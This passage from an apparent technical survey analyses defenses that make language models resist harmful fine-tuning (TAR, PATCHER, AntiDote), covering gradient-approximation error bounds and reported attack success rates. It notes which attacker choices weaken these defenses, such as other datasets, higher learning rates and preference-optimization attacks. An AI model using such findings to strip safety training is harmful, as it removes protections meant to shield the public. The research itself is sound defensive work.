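Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, analyzed the truncated backward pass for a variable $\phi$ that influences every training step, such as the weight on each training example. Let $B_t$ describe how a small change in $\phi$ directly changes the weights at step $t$, with $B_0$ for its effect on the starting weights. If the outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ depends on $\phi$ only through the final weights, its exact gradient is

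$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} B_t\,(I-\eta H_t)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(z_K).$$

Each term follows the influence of $\phi$ from one step to the end of training. Truncated backpropagation keeps only the terms for the last $s$ steps, so the software has to save only the last $s$ sets of weights.

The dropped terms all contain the last $s$ factors $I - \eta H_t$. Suppose the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\mu > 0$ in every direction, and that the learning rate is at most the inverse of the largest curvature. Each factor then shrinks a vector to at most $1-\eta\mu$ times its length. Adding up the dropped terms as a geometric series gives

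$$\lVert\text{error}\rVert \le \frac{(1-\eta\mu)^s}{\eta\mu}\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{out}}(z_K)\rVert\,\max_{t \le K-s}\lVert B_t\rVert.$$

The bound decays exponentially in $s$, at a rate that depends on the smallest curvature. The fraction in front falls to about 0.05 at $s = 50$ when $\eta\mu = 0.1$, but takes about 750 steps to get there when $\eta\mu = 0.01$.

Shaban and colleagues also give a bound for a loss that is strongly convex only around the last part of the run. Negative curvature earlier in training can double a change at every step, so the bound has a factor of $2^{K-s+1}$ instead of $1/(\eta\mu)$. For a 100-step run with 50 differentiated steps, that factor is about $2\times10^{15}$, too large for the bound to be useful.

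They also prove that differentiating through just one step can be enough to reach an exact stationary point, where the true gradient is zero. The result requires a sufficiently long inner run, a small learning rate and several conditions on the losses. One condition is that any direct effect of $\phi$ on the outer loss must not conflict too strongly with its effect through training.

Their counterexample violates that condition while keeping the training loss strongly convex. The inner loop minimizes $\frac{1}{2}(z-\phi)^2$, and the outer loss is $\frac{1}{2}z_K^2$ plus a term that depends directly on $\phi$. Suppose that term is $\frac{1}{2}(\phi-1)^2$, the learning rate is 0.1, and the inner loop runs long enough to converge, so that $z_K = \phi$. The exact gradient is $\phi + (\phi - 1)$, which is zero at $\phi = 0.5$. Differentiating through only one inner step gives $0.1\phi + (\phi-1)$,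 which is zero at about $0.91$. The outer loss is 0.25 at the correct solution and 0.42 at the truncated one. More outer updates can't correct this, because the truncated gradient understates one of two opposing terms.

A defense with a usefulness loss has the same structure, because that loss depends directly on the original weights.

### What truncation costs in other applications

Shaban and colleagues found that truncating the backward pass reduced performance only slightly on several small problems. In one, half the training labels for handwritten digits were wrong, and the outer loop learned a weight for each of 5,000 examples. The inner loop ran for 100 steps. Test accuracy was 87.5 percent when they differentiated through one step, 88.1 percent with five and 88.3 percent with all 100. The outer loop still converged to a point where the true gradient wasn't zero, although the problem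 met nearly all the conditions of the convergence theorem.

They also compared the two kinds of truncation on a test of classifying handwritten characters from one example per class. After 15,000 outer updates, a 50-step inner loop scored 97.7 percent with one differentiated step and 97.8 percent with ten. A one-step inner loop, differentiated in full, scored 96.6 percent. This suggests that simulating a longer run can help even when almost none of it is differentiated. However, the one-step loop was four times as fast per update, and the comparison used equal numbers of updates rather than equal time.

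In the same experiment, the relative gradient error fell exponentially with the number of differentiated steps only when the inner loss included a penalty that held the network's weights near fixed centers. An attacker has no reason to add such a penalty.

Truncation reduced accuracy more in the data-condensation experiments of Shen and colleagues, where the outer loop designs a few synthetic training images. With one image per class for CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on images designed with truncated gradients reached 20.8 percent accuracy, compared with 34.1 percent for full gradients. With 50 images per class, the figures were 49.2 and 56.4 percent. This is good evidence that a biased gradient can reduce final performance. However, unlike a defender's variable, the synthetic images influence every training step, as do the example weights above.

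### When only the starting weights vary

A defender changes $\theta$, which enters the attack only at step 0, so in the formula above $B_0$ is the identity matrix and every other $B_t$ is zero. Keeping only the terms for the last $s$ steps drops the $B_0$ term, which is the only nonzero one, so the estimate is exactly zero. Its relative gradient error is 1 no matter how many attack steps the defender differentiates, unless the chain reaches $\theta$.

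This is consistent with the error bound, which limits only the absolute error. When the attack loss is strongly convex, the exact meta-gradient of a long attack is tiny, so an estimate of zero is close to it in absolute terms but useless for choosing a direction.

The remedy is to treat the earlier steps as the identity. The defender writes the weights at step $K-s$ as $\theta$ plus a fixed displacement, and then differentiates the remaining $s$ steps exactly:

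$$\hat g_s = (I-\eta H_{K-s})\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K).$$

The defender stops the backward pass after $s$ steps and applies the resulting vector to the original weights. This vector is the first-order estimate when $s = 0$ and the exact meta-gradient when $s = K$. If the attacker uses Adam, the defender can also treat the optimizer's running averages at step $K-s$ as constants.

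The table applies this to the ten-step attack in the two-coordinate example. The estimates and the middle column of errors are for the usual loss, $-z_1-z_2$. The last column is for a defender whose loss depends only on the first coordinate.

| Differentiated steps $s$ | Estimate for $-z_1-z_2$ | Relative error for $-z_1-z_2$ | Relative error for $-z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-(1,\ 1)$ | 1.11 | 1,023 |
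| 1 | $-(0.5,\ 0.990)$ | 0.56 | 511 |
| 2 | $-(0.25,\ 0.980)$ | 0.29 | 255 |
| 5 | $-(0.031,\ 0.951)$ | 0.06 | 31 |
| 8 | $-(0.004,\ 0.923)$ | 0.02 | 3 |
| 10 | $-(0.001,\ 0.904)$ | 0 | 0 |

Differentiating through five steps removes most of the error for the usual loss. If the defender adds the earlier penalty of half the squared distance from $(1,1)$, the weights settle at about $(1.031, 1.951)$ with $s = 5$. The combined loss there is $-1.313$, almost as low as the $-1.314$ reached with the exact gradient.

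The example suits this method because one direction is steep and the other is nearly flat. If each attack step multiplies a change by $q$, the estimate keeps $q^s$ of it and the exact gradient keeps $q^K$. The difference is

$$q^s\left(1 - q^{K-s}\right).$$

For the steep first coordinate, $q = 0.5$, so five steps are enough to make $q^s$ small. For the flat second coordinate, $q = 0.99$, so the five skipped steps would have changed the gradient by only 5 percent.

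The largest absolute errors occur in directions of intermediate curvature. For a 500-step attack with 50 differentiated steps, the worst case among stable, non-oscillating directions has $\eta\lambda \approx 0.005$. The attack keeps about 8 percent of a change in that direction, but the estimate keeps 77 percent. A language model's Hessian could have many such directions, and the success of five steps in two dimensions doesn't show how many steps a language model would need.

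### A small error is not always small enough

In the last column of the table, the defender's loss is $-z_1$, so no flat direction dominates the gradient. The exact meta-gradient is $-(0.001, 0)$, and the estimate with $s = 5$ is $-(0.031, 0)$. The absolute error in the first coordinate is the same as before, but the exact gradient is now almost a thousand times shorter, so the relative error is much larger.

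Since only one coordinate matters here, the estimate still points in the right direction. The defender could correct for its size by making the outer learning rate 32 times smaller, but would have to know that factor. Without this correction, and with the same distance penalty, the defender moves the first coordinate by about 0.031, and the resulting penalty is 16 times the reduction in post-attack loss.

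The estimate's direction is also wrong if the loss depends slightly on the second coordinate. For $-z_1 - 0.01z_2$, the exact meta-gradient is about $-(0.001, 0.009)$, but the estimate with $s = 5$ is about $-(0.031, 0.010)$. Its relative error is 3.3 and its cosine similarity to the exact meta-gradient is 0.39. The error therefore depends on the defender's loss as well as on the curvature of the attack. If the loss mostly depends on features of the model that an attack quickly overwrites, the defender has to differentiate through more steps to find the small part that survives.

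The error in the gradient estimate's length also grows with the number of attack steps. If the attack in the example runs for 500 steps and the defender differentiates through five of them, the estimate for the usual loss has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the true gradient but is about 145 times too long. The defender would conclude that 95 percent of a gain in the second coordinate survives the attack, when less than 1 percent does.

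Differentiating a few steps can correct one of the worst failures of the first-order estimate, which is a wrong sign. At an attack learning rate of 0.398, a small step against the first-order estimate for a nine-step attack raises the post-attack loss. With one differentiated step the estimate becomes about $(0.990, -0.960)$, close in direction to the exact $(0.914, -0.694)$. More generally, if the Hessian is the same throughout the attack,

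$$g\cdot\hat g_s = \sum_i v_i^2(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{K+s},$$

where $v_i$ are again the components of the defender's gradient along the eigenvectors. If $K+s$ is even, no term is negative, so the estimate can't point uphill even when the attack overshoots or the curvature is negative. Hessians do change along a real attack, so a defender can't count on this.

Differentiating only 50 steps of a 500-step attack cuts the memory for saved weights by 90 percent. The defender still has to run all 500 steps at every outer update, so simulating the attack takes just as long. A limited literature search found no tamper-resistance defense that uses a truncated backward pass, and so no direct evidence of how well one would work.

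### Short-horizon bias

Defenders prefer to shorten the attack because this saves memory and time. But the best choice for a short run can be a poor one for a long run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They call it short-horizon bias, where the horizon is the number of inner steps after which the outer loop measures the loss.

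Their model problem is a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. A high learning rate makes steady progress along directions of low curvature, but noise keeps the weights bouncing along directions of high curvature. Lowering the learning rate damps the bouncing, which reduces the loss immediately. An outer loop with a short horizon therefore lowers the learning rate too soon, and progress along the low-curvature directions becomes very slow.

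In a version with 1,000 dimensions, Wu and colleagues compared learning-rate and momentum schedules after 250 steps. Choosing each step's values to minimize the loss at the next step gave a final loss of 63.9. Optimizing the whole schedule for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25. Even the best fixed learning rate and momentum gave a loss of 42.2, lower than looking one step ahead.

A longer horizon didn't necessarily fix the problem in a real network. In one experiment, learning-rate schedules for a small digit classifier were fitted with horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 training steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step schedule. Short horizons gave better results early in training and worse results later.

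Wu and colleagues could attribute these failures to the objective rather than to poor gradients, because they deliberately used unbiased gradients and many outer updates. Computing the meta-gradient of a short attack exactly would therefore not solve the problem for a defender.

The mechanism is different for starting weights. Learning-rate bias needs both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead was optimal on a quadratic loss without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction. The two-coordinate example has no noise, but shortening the attack still changes the meta-gradient. For the loss $-z_1-z_2$, the meta-gradient is $-(0.5, 0.990)$ after a one-step attack and $-(0.031, 0.951)$ after five steps, compared with $-(0.001, 0.904)$ after ten. Unequal curvature is enough to bias the meta-gradient for starting weights, because a short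 attack has not yet erased changes that a longer one will.

The five-step result is identical to the truncated estimate with $s = 5$ only because the Hessian and the defender's gradient are both constant in this example. If the defender maximizes the attacker's loss instead, the defender's gradient depends on where the attack ends. A five-step attack then estimates the ten-step meta-gradient with a relative error of 0.12, while running all ten steps and differentiating only the last five gives an error of 0.05.

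Wu and colleagues point out that few-shot learning avoids short-horizon bias because the model really will train for only a few steps. This justification doesn't apply to defenders who borrow short inner loops from that field, since the attacker decides when to stop. Along a direction with $\eta\lambda = 0.005$, 73 percent of a change remains after 64 attack steps, but less than 1 percent remains after 1,000. Protection that depends on such directions can therefore withstand every simulated attack and still fail during a long real one.

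### Attack length in TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tested how the length of the simulated attack affects TAR. They trained versions of the biosecurity defense with $K$ at 8, 16, 32 and 64, then attacked each with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on data not used to train the defense. The attacker's loss always plateaued before dropping, and the plateau was higher and lasted longer for larger $K$. They reported loss curves but not harmful accuracy for each $K$, so the results show how long the attack stalled but not how much hazardous knowledge it recovered.

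The protection lasted much longer than the simulated attacks. In a separate test of the model trained with $K = 64$, the attacker's cross-entropy loss never fell below 7 during 1,000 steps. The entropy that TAR's defender rewards stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, three times the length of the simulated attack. By comparison, a model protected with LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range of losses associated with recovered knowledge.

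However, the 1,000-step result depends on the order of the training data. After other researchers reported this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a data-loading library had been replacing their random seeds with a default, so their test attacks used data orders that had already been used to train the defense. After correcting the error, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. In all five runs, the plateau lasted for 500 steps, then the loss varied considerably from run to run.

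So 500 steps is the better-supported figure for the plateau, though only for this kind of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less consistent against attacks that train only a small set of added weights and against some unfamiliar learning rates. They don't mention repeating the comparison of $K$ with different data orders, so differences late in those curves could be partly due to chance.

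Even if the trend with $K$ is real, it has more than one explanation. A 64-step attack may be a better objective, because the loss after 64 steps resembles the loss after 1,000 more closely than the loss after eight does. But the defender's gradient also changes with $K$, since it is computed at different weights, and gradients from later in the attack might be a better estimate of the meta-gradient for the 1,000-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues did not compute that meta-gradient, so it is unknown whether the error in estimating it fell, rose or stayed the same as $K$ increased.

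TAR uses the identity as the attack Jacobian at every $K$, so a more accurate Jacobian can't explain the improvement. The estimate may even become less accurate, relative to the attack it simulates, as the attack gets longer. For the loss $-z_1-z_2$ in the two-coordinate example, the first-order estimate is $-(1,1)$ at any length, but its relative error grows from 1.08 for an eight-step attack to 2.11 for a 64-step attack. The trend in TAR therefore suggests that a longer attack can help without a better Jacobian, but it doesn't show how much a better Jacobian would add.

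Attack length also changes how many gradients TAR averages in each outer update. If TAR samples every fourth step, it averages two for an eight-step attack and sixteen for a 64-step attack. A longer attack also trains on more harmful data and takes more computation. Any of these differences could contribute to a longer plateau.

To separate the explanations, a defender would have to vary one thing at a time. They could fix the attack at 64 steps, with the same data and the same sampled points, and compare $s = 0$ with $s = 8$ and $s = 64$. Any difference in resistance would come from the gradient. They could also vary $K$ with exact gradients and a fixed number of sampled points, which would isolate the objective much better. These runs would take a lot of compute for a model with 8 billion weights but would be feasible for a smaller one.

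Published results for the same method can also be hard to compare because implementations may simulate attacks of different lengths. Hossain and colleagues note that the version of TAR accompanying T-Vaccine, another defense, simulates one step of stochastic gradient descent, while the original simulates 64 steps of AdamW. If that version resists attacks poorly, that is weak evidence about the original, because the trend with $K$ suggests that much of TAR's resistance depends on the longer attack.

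## Reusing one attack displacement for many defense updates

TAR simulates a new attack for every outer update, so a longer attack makes every update slower. PATCHER, the defense in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, spreads the cost of a long attack over many updates. Each loop of the method has three steps:

1. The defender copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
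2. The defender computes the attack displacement $\delta$, which PATCHER's developers call the attack vector.
3. The defender makes 1,000 updates to the original weights while holding $\delta$ fixed.

These updates minimize

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The term at $\theta+\delta$ trains the model to stay safe after an attack, and the term at $\theta$ trains it to be safe on release.

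PATCHER's main experiments use 15 loops, for a total of 15,000 defense updates and 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million steps.

### The missing Jacobian and the stale displacement

Adding a fixed displacement to the weights gives the first-order estimate, as long as the displacement comes from an attack on the current weights. After a few updates it no longer does. Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the displacement of an attack that starts at $\theta$, let $\theta_0$ be the weights at which the defender last ran the attack, and let $J$ be the attack Jacobian at $\theta$. The error in the gradient of the post-attack loss is then

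$$\underbrace{\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta(\theta_0)) - \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta(\theta))}_{\text{stale displacement}} \;+\; \underbrace{(I-J^\top)\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta(\theta))}_{\text{missing Jacobian}}.$$

The two errors are related. If the attack loss is quadratic, the displacement changes by $(J-I)(\theta-\theta_0)$ when the defender updates the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$. Both errors are therefore largest in directions where the attack erases the defender's changes.

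To show staleness in the two-coordinate example, we need a different defender's loss, because the gradient of $-z_1-z_2$ is the same everywhere. Suppose the model is safest at $(1,1)$, and the defender minimizes half the squared distance from there. The ten-step attack moves the model from $(1,1)$ to $(0.001, 0.904)$, a displacement of $-(0.999, 0.096)$. The loss at the end of the attack is 0.504.

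With $\alpha = 1$, the defender holds this displacement fixed and moves the weights to $(1.999, 1.096)$. Adding the displacement to these weights gives exactly $(1,1)$, so the defender measures a loss of zero. But a new attack starting from them ends at $(0.002, 0.991)$, where the loss is 0.498, barely lower than before.

Refreshing the displacement removes the staleness but leaves the Jacobian error. In the second coordinate, a few refreshes bring the weight to 1.106, and an attack starting there ends at the desired value of 1. In the first coordinate, each loop raises the weight by almost 1. After 15 loops the weight is 15.9, and a new attack still brings it down to 0.016. A defender with the exact gradient would barely change that coordinate at first.

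PATCHER's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ limits the damage. The term at $\theta$ pulls the weights back, and the first coordinate settles near 2.

### How the error bound depends on attack length

PATCHER's developers prove an upper bound on the relative gradient error $\sigma$ when the simulated attack has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, the real one has $T_{\text{test}}$, and the displacement is fresh:

$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{(1-\eta M_+G)^{T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}}}}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\eta M_-)^{T_{\text{test}}}} - 1.$$

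Here $M_-$ is the largest absolute curvature of the attack loss in a region containing the attacks, and $M_+$ is the most that the gradient of the safe loss can change per unit of distance in that region. At every step from $T_{\text{train}}$ to $T_{\text{test}}$, the attacker's gradient is at most $G$ times as long as the gradient of the safe loss.

The proof assumes that both attacks use plain gradient descent with the same learning rate $\eta$ and the same data. It also assumes that the attack loss is twice continuously differentiable, that the simulated attack is no longer than the real one, that $\eta$ is below both $1/M_-$ and $1/(M_+G)$, and that the exact meta-gradient is nonzero.

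The factor with $M_-$ comes from the missing Jacobian. Each attack step can shrink a vector to $1-\eta M_-$ times its length, so the vector before it is multiplied by the Jacobian can be up to $(1-\eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}}$ times as long as the exact meta-gradient. The factor with $M_+G$ comes from simulating fewer attack steps. During each omitted step, the safe loss's gradient can change by up to a fraction $\eta M_+G$ of its length.

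A longer simulated attack reduces only the factor with $M_+G$. When $T_{\text{train}} = T_{\text{test}}$, that factor is 1 and the bound becomes

$$(1-\eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}} - 1,$$

which no amount of extra simulation can lower.

In the two-coordinate example, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $M_-$ is 5, so this remainder is 1,023 for a ten-step attack. A defender whose loss is $-z_1$ has exactly that relative error, so the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the defender's loss. For a loss of $-z_1-z_2$, the error is only 1.11, however many steps the defender simulates. But for a defender who maximizes the attacker's loss, lengthening the simulated attack from five steps to ten lowers the error of the first-order estimate from 1.92 to 0.12.

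The assumption about $G$ becomes harder to satisfy as the defense improves. PATCHER trains toward weights where the safe loss stays low during an attack, and the gradient of that loss is close to zero near a minimum. The attacker's gradient usually isn't, so $G$ has to be large and the bound becomes weak.

### How the error bound depends on reuse

A separate bound covers reuse. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks both have $T$ steps, and that the defender has made $k$ plain gradient steps at the same learning rate $\eta$ since the last attack. Define

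$$R = \big[(1+\eta M_-)^T-1\big]\big[(1-\eta M_+)^{-k}-1\big].$$

The factor with $M_-$ limits how much the displacement can change for each unit that the defender moves. The factor with $M_+$ reflects how far the defender can move in $k$ updates. If $\eta$ is below both $1/M_-$ and $1/M_+$, and $R$ is below 1, then

$$\sigma \le \frac{(1-\eta M_-)^{-T}}{1-R} - 1.$$

With no reuse, $R$ is zero and the Jacobian part remains. For small $\eta$, staleness adds about $\eta^2 M_-M_+Tk$, while the Jacobian part is about $\eta M_-T$. The PATCHER paper concludes that reuse has a limited effect on the error, because staleness is second-order in the learning rate.

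The effect of staleness can be large even though it is second order in $\eta$, because $T$ and $k$ can be in the thousands. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, $k = 1{,}000$ and a curvature of 30 for both losses, staleness raises the bound from 0.09 to 0.13 for a 300-step attack, but from 0.82 to 1.56 for a 2,000-step attack, the length used in PATCHER's tests. The second-order term alone would predict an increase of 0.18 for the longer attack instead of 0.74. For that attack, staleness is enough to remove the guarantee that a small step against the estimate lowers the post-attack loss.

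### Whether the bound is informative

The Jacobian part alone limits how much curvature the theory can handle. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and 2,000 steps, it stays below 1 only if

$$M_- < 10^5\left(1-2^{-1/2000}\right) \approx 35.$$

PATCHER's simulated attacks have 300 steps, so the full bound also includes a difference of 1,700 steps. If $M_+G$ equals $M_-$, both must be below about 19.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient descent becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds about $2/\eta$. Here that threshold is 200,000, so a stable attack could have thousands of times the curvature at which the bound stops being useful.

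A limited literature search found no published measurement of the largest eigenvalue for full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in PATCHER's main experiments, or of a comparable model. Such measurements are rare because they take a lot of computation. Kalra and colleagues note that they can require hundreds of Hessian-vector products, and that fast attention code usually lacks the second derivatives needed for these products. Most existing studies use models with around 10 million weights.

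Work on larger models therefore relies on substitutes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates curvature from small perturbations of the weights and checks the estimate against true eigenvalues on a model with 14 million weights. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue for LoRA, which trains only low-rank additions to the weights, depends strongly on how these additions are initialized. Their values therefore can't be used in place of the eigenvalues of a Hessian over all the weights.

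A defender could get a partial answer by measuring critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which one more training step would raise the loss. This takes five or six forward passes, and Kalra and colleagues have done it for models with up to 7 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a roughly quadratic loss, critical sharpness can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, so a value above 35 along the attack would imply that the bound exceeds 1. A value below 35 would leave the question open, since other directions could be more sharply curved.

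The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas PATCHER uses AdamW for both the attack and the defense. If a weight's recent gradients have a typical size of 0.001, AdamW's rescaling makes a nominal learning rate of $10^{-5}$ act like 0.01, and the limit on curvature falls from 35 to about 0.035. Kalra and colleagues explain that the relevant curvature for such optimizers is that of the rescaled Hessian. The propositions would have to be restated for this curvature, including AdamW's changing running averages, before they could apply quantitatively to the experiments.

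A bound above 1 doesn't imply an error above 1, as the two-coordinate example shows. PATCHER may estimate its gradient well, but the propositions don't establish this, and PATCHER's developers didn't measure $\sigma$ on a language model.

### Results after real attacks

PATCHER's developers started from a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that followed instructions but had no safety training. They applied each defense to this model, then attacked it by training all its weights for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, made up of 200 harmful ones and 800 mathematics problems. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if Qwen3-Max, another language model, gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

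The table shows average attack success rates over five random seeds. AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful prompts. In the first three columns of results, the attacker's harmful examples come from BeaverTails, as in the simulated attack. In the fourth, they come from the ToxicDPO dataset.

| Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | AdvBench, ToxicDPO attack | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
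| Ordinary safety tuning | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% | 84.5% | 1.33 |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% | 77.7% | 3.32 |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 2.50 |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 71.4% | 2.25 |

PATCHER did far better than the other defenses when the attacker used the same kind of data as the defender. On AdvBench, most of that advantage disappeared when the harmful data came from ToxicDPO. Defending against a displacement from one dataset evidently protects only partially against displacements from another.

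The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three prompt sets, Qwen3-Max judges 51 percent of answers harmful after ordinary safety tuning and 21 percent after PATCHER. With four other language models as judges, the averages range from 13.5 to 21.6 percent for ordinary tuning and from 10.2 to 16.9 percent for PATCHER. PATCHER has the lowest average under every judge, but its lead over ordinary tuning shrinks from 30 points with Qwen3-Max to between 3 and 6 with the others. To check Qwen3-Max, a student labeled 650 answers by hand and agreed with 74 to 81 percent of its harmful verdicts, depending on the prompt set.

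Ordinary tuning, Vaccine and Booster each trained for 15,000 updates, the same number as PATCHER's defense stage, although PATCHER also ran 4,500 attack steps. TAR had only 250 outer updates, but each included a 64-step attack, for a total of 16,000 attack steps. PATCHER's developers chose 250 updates to match the other defenses' training budgets and otherwise followed TAR's official recipe for protecting refusals, with a direct preference optimization loss every fourth attack step and simulated learning rates of $2\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$.

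That budget of 250 updates with a batch size of 4 may have been too small to teach TAR's starting model, which had no safety training, to refuse. Results without any fine-tuning attack support this. When the attacker put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the TAR model complied with 40.5 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 12.0 percent for ordinary tuning. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER's developers ran out of memory when training TAR, so they used the officially released model. The fine-tuning attack's success rate on AdvBench was 80.8 percent against that model, better than ordinary tuning's 90.7 but worse than PATCHER's 56.4. The 91.2 percent in the table is therefore weak evidence against TAR as a method. Comparing TAR with PATCHER also doesn't test whether a better Jacobian would help, because both use the identity.

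### Varying the attack length and the reuse period

PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack had only 50 steps. Attack success fell quickly as the length rose to 300 steps and then leveled off. The PATCHER paper attributes the gain to a smaller gradient error, as its attack-length bound suggests. It suggests the gain levels off because training and test attacks use different data, so their paths diverge as they get longer.

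The effect measured in the experiment is much larger than the bound predicts. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 simulated steps to 300 reduces the difference in length from 1,950 steps to 1,700, or by 13 percent. If $M_-$ and $M_+G$ are both 15, the bound falls from 0.81 to 0.74. The actual gradient error could have fallen by more than the bound did. But as with TAR, the longer attack may instead give a better objective, because its larger displacement produces weights more like those a real attacker reaches.

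Reusing each displacement for longer weakened the defense:

| Updates per displacement | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

PATCHER's main results use the 1,000-update setting, the weakest of the three. PATCHER cites the similar results at 200 and 500 updates to support its claim that moderate reuse hurts results only slightly. The rise at 1,000 is consistent with the displacement growing more stale as it is reused.

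The paper doesn't state whether every run had the same total number of defense updates, which affects how to interpret the comparison. If every run had 15,000 updates, reusing each displacement for 200 updates would require 75 attacks, and reusing it for 1,000 would require 15. Shorter reuse would then give the defender more varied displacements as well as fresher ones. If every run instead had 15 attacks, the 200-update version would have had only 3,000 defense updates. It still gave the best average result, so this would be stronger evidence that stale displacements do harm. The paper also notes that frequent refreshing adds computation, which fits a fixed total of updates better.

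A version of PATCHER that runs the attack and the defense in parallel adds a different kind of staleness. The defender subtracts its current weights from attacked weights that started from an older copy, so the displacement also includes the reverse of the defender's changes since then. In the earlier example, after the defender has moved to $(1.999, 1.096)$, this gives a displacement of $-0.191$ in the second coordinate, while a new attack would move it by only $-0.105$. The parallel version cut training time by 31 percent. Its attack success rate was 19.0 percent on AdvBench, close to the original's 18.2 percent, but 26.1 percent on BeaverTails, compared with the original's 18.1 percent. It also used 500 attack steps instead of 300, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness.

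In PATCHER's experiments, attack success fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 1, but at 1 the model could become incoherent. In the last loop, the safe loss at $\theta+\delta$ minus the safe loss at $\theta$ approached zero at $\alpha = 0.5$ and became strongly negative at larger values, so at those values the model was safer with the displacement than without it.

The same pattern appears if the defender merely shifts the weights to offset $\delta$. If the safe loss is half the squared distance from its minimum, the best response to a fixed displacement is to move the weights from that minimum by $-\alpha\delta$. The gap is then $\tfrac12(1-2\alpha)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$ and negative above it. A gap of zero for one fixed displacement is therefore weak evidence that the model has become insensitive to attacks. The new attack in each loop provides better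 evidence. The safe loss rose more slowly during later simulated attacks than earlier ones, so some protection transferred to displacements the defender had not yet trained against.

Real attackers can also choose settings that produce displacements different from the simulated one. PATCHER trains against a simulated attack with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. When the real attack used $5\times10^{-5}$, the average attack success rate was 64.4 percent, compared with 79.9 for ordinary tuning. When the attacker started with 1,000 steps of direct preference optimization, which directly lowered the probability of refusals, the success rate was 42.1 or 44.6 percent for PATCHER and 40.7 or 46.8 for ordinary tuning, depending on the setting. PATCHER's developers suggest simulating attacks with several learning rates, optimizers and losses.

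### Generating the displacement with a network

A trained network can also supply the displacement. In *AntiDote* (2025), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train an adversary network that reads the defended model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a low-rank change to its weights. Generating this change takes one pass through a small network instead of a fine-tuning run, so the defender can compute a new displacement for every update.

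The two networks train in turns, with one held fixed while the other trains. The adversary learns to produce changes that make the defended model prefer harmful answers. The defender trains a set of low-rank weights so that the altered model prefers safe answers, and a separate loss on the unaltered model preserves its usefulness.

Because the activations depend on the defender's weights, so does the displacement. Write it as $\delta(\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the weights the defender trains. The exact gradient for this adversary is

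$$\left(I+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L_{\text{def}}(\theta+\delta(\theta)).$$

Software can compute the gradient through the adversary network by ordinary backpropagation, without Hessians or saved attack steps. Sanyal and colleagues describe this as end-to-end gradient flow "without the need for biased approximations". However, they don't specify in their algorithm whether the defender's gradient passes through the activations that the adversary reads. If it doesn't, AntiDote treats the displacement as a constant and uses the first-order estimate. The envelope theorem would justify that estimate only if the adversary produced the worst permitted change for every prompt.

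Even an exact gradient would only describe how AntiDote's adversary network responds to a change in the defended model. A real attacker's fine-tuning run may respond quite differently, and AntiDote's training does not make the two responses match.

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether reading live activations helps by giving the adversary a fixed embedding of the prompt instead. They then fine-tuned the defended models on data that was 20 percent harmful. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers 5.7 percent of the time with live activations and 33.1 percent with the fixed embedding, about the same as the 33.7 percent for ordinary safety tuning. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 9.9 percent with live activations and 34.8 percent with the fixed embedding.

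With a fixed embedding, the displacement no longer depends on the defender's weights while the adversary is frozen, so the first-order gradient is exact for that adversary. The resulting defense was still much weaker. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to outdated attacks, because the adversary gets no information about how the defended model has changed. But the fixed embedding also removes any gradient through the activations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a weaker adversary from the effect of losing that part of the gradient.

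## Implicit differentiation at the end of the attack

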